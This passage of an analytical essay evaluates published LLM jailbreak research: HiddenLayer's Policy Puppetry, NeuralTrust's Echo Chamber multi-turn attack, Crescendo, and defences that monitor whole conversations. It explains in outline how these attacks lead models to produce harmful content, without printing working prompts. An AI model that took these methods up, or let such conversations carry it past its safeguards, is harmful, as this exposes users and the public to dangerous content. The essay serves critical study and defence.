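The three exceptions are OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, all models that reason at length before answering. The adjustments may not have been minor, since McCauley and colleagues elsewhere in the post describe the versions for o1 and Gemini 2.5 as "quite a bit more complex".

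The table is reasonable evidence that the technique transfers between models. In TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025), McCauley said the team found the prompt while working on ChatGPT 4o and was surprised when it worked on "practically all other models". Developing a prompt on one model and then trying it on the rest is a fairer test of transfer than writing 21 separate prompts. HiddenLayer also shows screenshots of harmful answers from seven of the models.

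The table is much weaker evidence of universality because it doesn't break down the results by subject. HiddenLayer names several kinds of harmful content and prints four example requests, but readers can't tell whether it tried all of them on every model or whether the attack failed on some subjects.

It also doesn't give the number of attempts. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and a tester tries it 50 times on each model, the chance that it works at least once on every one of the 21 models is about 90%, assuming the tries are independent. So a column of 21 yeses could describe a technique that nearly always works or one that usually fails.

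There is also no baseline showing how the models respond without the jailbreak. If any of the 21 models had guardrails as weak as those of Unit 42's Model 6, a "Yes" for that model would be weak evidence that the jailbreak worked. Repeated tries make this problem worse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to open-weight models, which anyone can download, and collected 100 answers to each request. An AI judge with a detailed scoring guide gave a success rate of 50%.

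Finally, HiddenLayer does not explain who or what decided that an answer was harmful. In the same study, attacks written in less common languages scored 96.0% when any answer without typical refusal phrases counted as a success, and 2.7% under the AI judge. Policy Puppetry seems especially prone to this problem because it dictates the form of the answer and asks for fiction, so a model could write a dramatic scene that contains neither a refusal nor usable instructions. The screenshots suggest that some answers went further than that, but seven chosen examples can't show how many.

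A more defensible claim would be that one prompt got at least one harmful answer from each of 18 models, and that a modified version did so from three more. That result would still have been notable in April 2025.

None of the companies seems to have replied publicly. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* reports HiddenLayer's claims without a response from any of the companies. There seem to be no published success rates for the original prompt on the leading models of 2026.

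Fixed prompts of this general type have become much less effective against at least some new models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed templates were the weakest of four kinds of attack, succeeding less than 3% of the time on Claude Opus 4.8 and less than 0.5% on Claude Fable 5. The study counted a success only when four of five judges agreed. The rates are for templates as a group, not Policy Puppetry in particular.

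Other models remain easier to break. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that combining simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. HiddenLayer's prompt also combined such techniques.

### Publishing a working prompt

HiddenLayer published its full template, a shortened version and some example requests. It does not mention warning any of the companies first, though it may have done so privately.

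The best argument for publishing is that others can check the work, which they cannot do with Unit 42's tests. *Strong but Brittle* (2025), a paper on guardrails that rely on a model's reasoning, used HiddenLayer's template, copied directly from the blog post, as a comparison attack. A hospital or bank with its own chatbot could test it with the same template.

Private reports are also easier to ignore than public posts, and Kuszmar's experience was not unusual. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may even have a reason to ignore such reports, since a written record of a known risk could help someone sue them.

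Even so, Barton-Cooper and Gleave oppose posting powerful jailbreaks openly, because criminals can use them before the developer reacts. HiddenLayer strengthened their case by calling Policy Puppetry a "point-and-shoot approach" that required no expertise. If that was accurate, HiddenLayer gave every reader of its post a dangerous tool. If it was an exaggeration, publication did less harm, but the discovery was also less important than advertised.

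The value of warning the companies first depends largely on whether they could have fixed the problem. In a companion post, HiddenLayer argues that it would be extremely difficult to mitigate properly, because retraining a model against one trick tends to leave room for another and removing the relevant material from its training data is impractical. If that is right, a 45-day delay would have achieved little.

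But a developer can block a known prompt without retraining the model by updating a content filter, which Quanta Magazine describes as much cheaper and easier to deploy than the alternatives. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. HiddenLayer must accept some of this, because the product it recommends in both posts detects attacks from outside the model. The same reasoning implies that advance warning would have been useful.

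The argument for delay is weaker for the nine of the 21 models whose weights are public, those from Meta, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral, because the developers can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Someone with the weights can also remove the guardrails by further training, so a jailbreak prompt adds less danger.

HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in its findings, and its companion post ends with an invitation to request a demo. This interest doesn't make the findings false, but it makes the missing numbers more of a problem. The main post includes a picture of HiddenLayer's platform detecting Policy Puppetry, but gives no catch rate or count of harmless messages blocked by mistake. Recognising a template that the company's own staff wrote is also an easy test.

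HiddenLayer released the part of its work most useful to attackers and left out the measurements readers needed to judge its claim. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose nearly the reverse. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable waiting period. Anthropic's mid-2026 programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks already allows publication once the researcher has agreed the timing with the company. Researchers don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may report the same jailbreak to other developers.

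The CERT/CC route that eventually worked for Kuszmar has also become easier to find. In July 2026 researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's system. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review each report and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with every affected company. Companies can still choose not to respond.

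## Echo Chamber, from the first blog post to Grok 4, GPT-5 and a research paper

NeuralTrust announced Echo Chamber two months after HiddenLayer's Policy Puppetry. Policy Puppetry was a single message that anyone could copy, whereas Echo Chamber is an ordinary-looking conversation in which the user never openly asks for the forbidden content. NeuralTrust later tried it on two newly released models, then compared it with older jailbreaks in a research paper.

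### How it works

In Echo Chamber, the user gives harmless-looking hints that lead the model to write something suggestive, then asks it to expand on parts of its own answer. NeuralTrust says this works because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written, so each reply goes a little further than the last.

Crescendo, an earlier jailbreak from Microsoft, also builds on the model's own replies. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes starting with an innocent question related to the forbidden subject and asking for slightly more each time. An Echo Chamber user instead hints and lets the model make the connection. NeuralTrust sometimes combines the two methods.

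Nobody seems to have tested the consistency explanation on Echo Chamber, but a study of Crescendo offers relevant evidence. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, studied five successful Crescendo conversations on two versions of a small Llama model. They trained probes on the models' internal states to tell harmful answers from harmless ones. The probes were over 99% accurate on single requests. But as the researchers placed more of the conversation before the same harmful answer, the probes classified less of that answer as harmful.

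The researchers then pasted each conversation into one user message, so the model's earlier replies no longer appeared to be its own. The probe results hardly changed, and the attack generally still worked. This suggests the earlier text matters much more than who wrote it. An attacker still benefits from having the model write the text, because the attacker may not know the material.

### The first blog post

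NeuralTrust's *Echo Chamber*, published on 23 June 2025, reports success rates above 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and above 40% for profanity and illegal activities.

It is unclear which models these figures describe. The post's summary names five, three from OpenAI and two from Google, but the results section describes tests on two unnamed models. The number of attempts is also inconsistent. NeuralTrust gives 200 per model, but ten attempts for each combination of eight categories and two sets of hints make 160. SecurityWeek's *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease* reports 200 attempts on each of the five models, or 1,000 in total, while the design in the post gives 320 across two models.

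NeuralTrust also gives no baseline for how often the models complied when asked directly, which matters because some of the requests may have been mild. It adapted its categories from Crescendo's. The violence task there is a story in which one man cuts another with a knife during a fight, which many chatbots would write if asked directly.

NeuralTrust contradicts itself in explaining why success rates differed between categories. It calls the four categories with the highest success rates the "most tightly guarded", then attributes the low rates for profanity and illegal activities to stricter enforcement in those areas.

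### Grok 4 and GPT-5

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two days later NeuralTrust announced that it had jailbroken the model with a combination of Echo Chamber and Crescendo. Pignati (2025), in *Grok-4 Jailbreak*, gives success rates of 67% for instructions for a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin. These come from manual tests, and Pignati doesn't give the number of attempts. A rate of 67% could mean 20 successes in 30 attempts or two in three. Two in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%.

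NeuralTrust revised the page in October 2026, and it now promotes the company's products, with a table of which to use for each kind of deployment. The three success rates match those in SecurityWeek's *Grok-4 Falls to a Jailbreak Two Days After Its Release*, from July 2025, but NeuralTrust has strengthened another claim. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that the extra push from Crescendo "typically succeeds within two iterations". On the revised page, NeuralTrust says it succeeded within two turns "in every case" where Echo Chamber had established a foothold. Pignati doesn't define a foothold, so readers can't check this.

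There is even less evidence on GPT-5. OpenAI released the model on 7 August 2025, and the next day Jordà (2025) reported a jailbreak of gpt-5-chat in *GPT-5 Jailbreak with Echo Chamber and Storytelling*. Jordà tried one objective, the Molotov cocktail, and recorded the outcome as "Successful instance observed". Jordà described the results as qualitative and gave no success rate.

Echo Chamber's contribution to that success is unclear. Hiding a dangerous subject in a harmless story and then asking for more detail closely resembles Deceptive Delight, which Unit 42 had published ten months earlier. The security firm Tenable (2025) also got Molotov cocktail instructions from GPT-5 within a day of its release, using a version of Crescendo and four questions.

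The press coverage made the GPT-5 result sound much bigger than it was. SecurityWeek's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It’s ‘Nearly Unusable’ for Enterprise* combines NeuralTrust's demonstration with separate tests by another security firm, SPLX. "Nearly unusable" is SPLX's verdict on the raw model. SecurityWeek also quotes NeuralTrust as describing "controlled trials", which overstates one observed success. Infosecurity Magazine's headline, *GPT-5 Safeguards Bypassed Using Storytelling-Driven Jailbreak*, is more accurate, since one success is enough to show that a bypass is possible.

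The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that lists both demonstrations. The OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* classes the first as an "AI Incident", the label for realised harm, rather than a hazard, the label for potential harm. The explanation, which the OECD marks as AI-generated and not its official view, first describes the harm as "the potential for injury" and then calls it realised. The OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* applies the same label to a single success. "Hazard" would have been the better label for both, because the instructions went to researchers testing the model and neither entry identifies anyone who was hurt. Anyone who measures harm from AI by counting incidents in the database will include these two.

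### The research paper

NeuralTrust's paper, released in January 2026, is much better evidence than its blog posts. In *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2025) automated the attack and ran it on 12 tasks against seven models. They ran Crescendo and the old DAN prompt on the same tasks. They confirmed that every model refused the plain requests, so the baseline success rate was zero.

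The paper gives percentages, which imply these counts:

| Target model | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 of 11 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 11 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
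| GPT-5 nano | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Total | 36 of 80 (45.0%) | 24 of 84 (28.6%) | 8 of 84 (9.5%) |

Twelve tasks on seven models should make 84 runs, but the paper reports only 80 for Echo Chamber and doesn't explain why. The other four may be missing because the model that wrote the attacks sometimes refused to do so. Echo Chamber's success rate would be 43% if all four were counted as failures and 48% if they were counted as successes, so it stays ahead either way.

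Echo Chamber's lead over Crescendo is less certain than it looks from the totals, because the runs cover so few tasks. It did better on eight tasks and Crescendo on two, with two ties. If the techniques were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

Crescendo did better on fraud, with 14 successes in 21 runs against Echo Chamber's 10 in 20. But two of the three fraud tasks are the same request, how to commit identity theft, in slightly different words. Echo Chamber did clearly better on one wording and Crescendo on the other. Such reversals are unsurprising with six or seven runs per task, so the results for single tasks mean little.

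Echo Chamber's advantage over Crescendo also disappears on the newest models tested. On GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano together, Echo Chamber succeeded in 4 of 23 runs and Crescendo in 5 of 24. The paper has no automated results for the full GPT-5 model or for Grok 4.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attacks, judged the answers and was also one of the targets. Leaving it out as a target barely changes the success rates. Echo Chamber's stays at 45%, and Crescendo's falls to 28%. Its role as judge matters more because errors in judging could affect every result. Alobaid and colleagues added a second judging step and reviewed the most successful prompts by hand. That review could catch answers wrongly counted as successes, but not successes that the judge missed.

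### Does a conversation just give the attacker more tries?

Alobaid and colleagues cite Yang and colleagues' objection that some multi-turn attacks may work largely because they amount to repeated sampling. Someone who meets a refusal during a conversation can reword the message and send it again. If each independent try has a 20% chance of success, four tries have a 59% chance of at least one success. A single-message jailbreak that gets only one try would look much worse, even if it were just as likely to work on each try.

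The objection applies to NeuralTrust's manual tests in the same paper. The researchers allowed up to four attempts per task and succeeded on 14 of 15 combinations of task and model. A technique with about a 50% chance of working on each attempt would be expected to do as well. Russinovich and colleagues also allowed up to four attempts in their manual tests of Crescendo.

The best evidence on the objection comes from Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, who ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. They first gave each attack its original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the model. They then limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts. Finally, they counted a success under those limits only if three different judges agreed. These are the success rates on GPT-4o:

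| Attack | Original settings | Limited tries | Limited tries, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 19.5% |

Yang and colleagues' objection fits ActorBreaker well, since limiting the tries cut its success rate by more than half, but it doesn't fit Crescendo, which rose from fourth place to first as the rules became stricter. For Foot-in-the-Door, the judge made a bigger difference than the number of tries. Zhang and colleagues still allowed some retries, so their test doesn't show how Crescendo would do with none.

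*MultiBreak* (2026) compares multi-turn conversations with single-message attacks on the same kinds of harmful request, allowing one attempt each, and finds that the conversations succeed more often. All the single-message attacks came from one tool, though, so a better tool might narrow the gap.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test Echo Chamber. In NeuralTrust's result, the objection applies most to Echo Chamber's lead over DAN, because DAN is one fixed message, while Echo Chamber can adapt over several turns. Six independent tries at DAN's 9.5% success rate would also give a 45% chance of at least one success. But DAN failed in all 48 runs against OpenAI's models, where Echo Chamber succeeded in 16 of 46, so extra tries probably don't explain the whole difference.

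Another weakness of the comparison with Crescendo is that NeuralTrust may have run a weak version of it. Crescendo succeeded in only 17% of NeuralTrust's runs on GPT-4.1, compared with 67% in Zhang and colleagues' strictest test on GPT-4o. Differences in the models and tasks may also explain the gap.

Attackers can retry too, so an attack that depends on retries is still real. The objection matters mainly for choosing a defence. If retries account for most of the attack's success, a company could limit them or suspend accounts after several refusals, but it needs to monitor the conversation if the conversation itself weakens the guardrail.

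### Monitoring the whole conversation

NeuralTrust recommends monitoring whole conversations and sells a product that does so, but its posts don't include a catch rate or a count of false alarms. Microsoft, which also sells filters, reported in 2024 that giving its existing input filters the whole conversation, without otherwise improving them, "significantly reduced" Crescendo's effectiveness, but it published no figures.

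Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the diagnosis better than it supports any particular product. *MultiBreak* found that messages that look benign alone can become jailbreaks within a conversation. Defences trained on single exchanges can fail against such conversations. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested one such defence, circuit breakers, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Its developers had cut the average success rate of single-message attacks to 3.8%, but 54.2% of automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded.

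The most encouraging results for conversation-level monitoring come from Anthropic's newest filters, described earlier, which judge each answer together with the conversation before it. Anthropic built them to protect its own models and tested them on requests about weapons of mass destruction, where a company can justify much more expensive protection than it could for hate speech or profanity.

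Showing a monitor more text may not be enough. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, probes trained on single requests rated harmful answers as less harmful when the earlier conversation was included. Microsoft's filters improved with more context, but they read the users' messages, not the model's internal states. A sensible design would check each answer with the conversation, to help with answers that make sense only in context, and again without it, to help with answers that the context makes look innocent.

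No one seems to have independently tested any such monitor against Echo Chamber. A useful test would run the same monitor on single messages and on whole conversations. It would also include harmless conversations about sensitive subjects, because a student asking about improvised weapons in the Second World War may send almost the same messages as a Crescendo attacker until the last question or two.

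### What the developers said

NeuralTrust's chief operating officer told Abdullahi (*AI Security Turning Point*, 2025) that the company had notified Google and OpenAI of the original technique. Alobaid and colleagues write that they notified the providers of all affected models before releasing their paper, which came with a public tool that automates the attack. They acknowledge that the tool makes jailbreaking easier, but argue that hiding the weakness would be riskier.

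None of the three companies seems to have replied publicly about Echo Chamber. NeuralTrust said it had contacted OpenAI about GPT-5 and received no answer (Çelebi, 2025, *Prompts behind the day one GPT-5 jailbreak*). OpenAI also didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. NeuralTrust published a day after GPT-5's release, so any advance warning must have been very short.

Tenable wrote on 11 August that OpenAI had said it was "implementing fixes" for a range of complaints about GPT-5, including hallucinations, so the fixes may have been unrelated to Echo Chamber. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report, so outsiders had no company figures to compare with NeuralTrust's.
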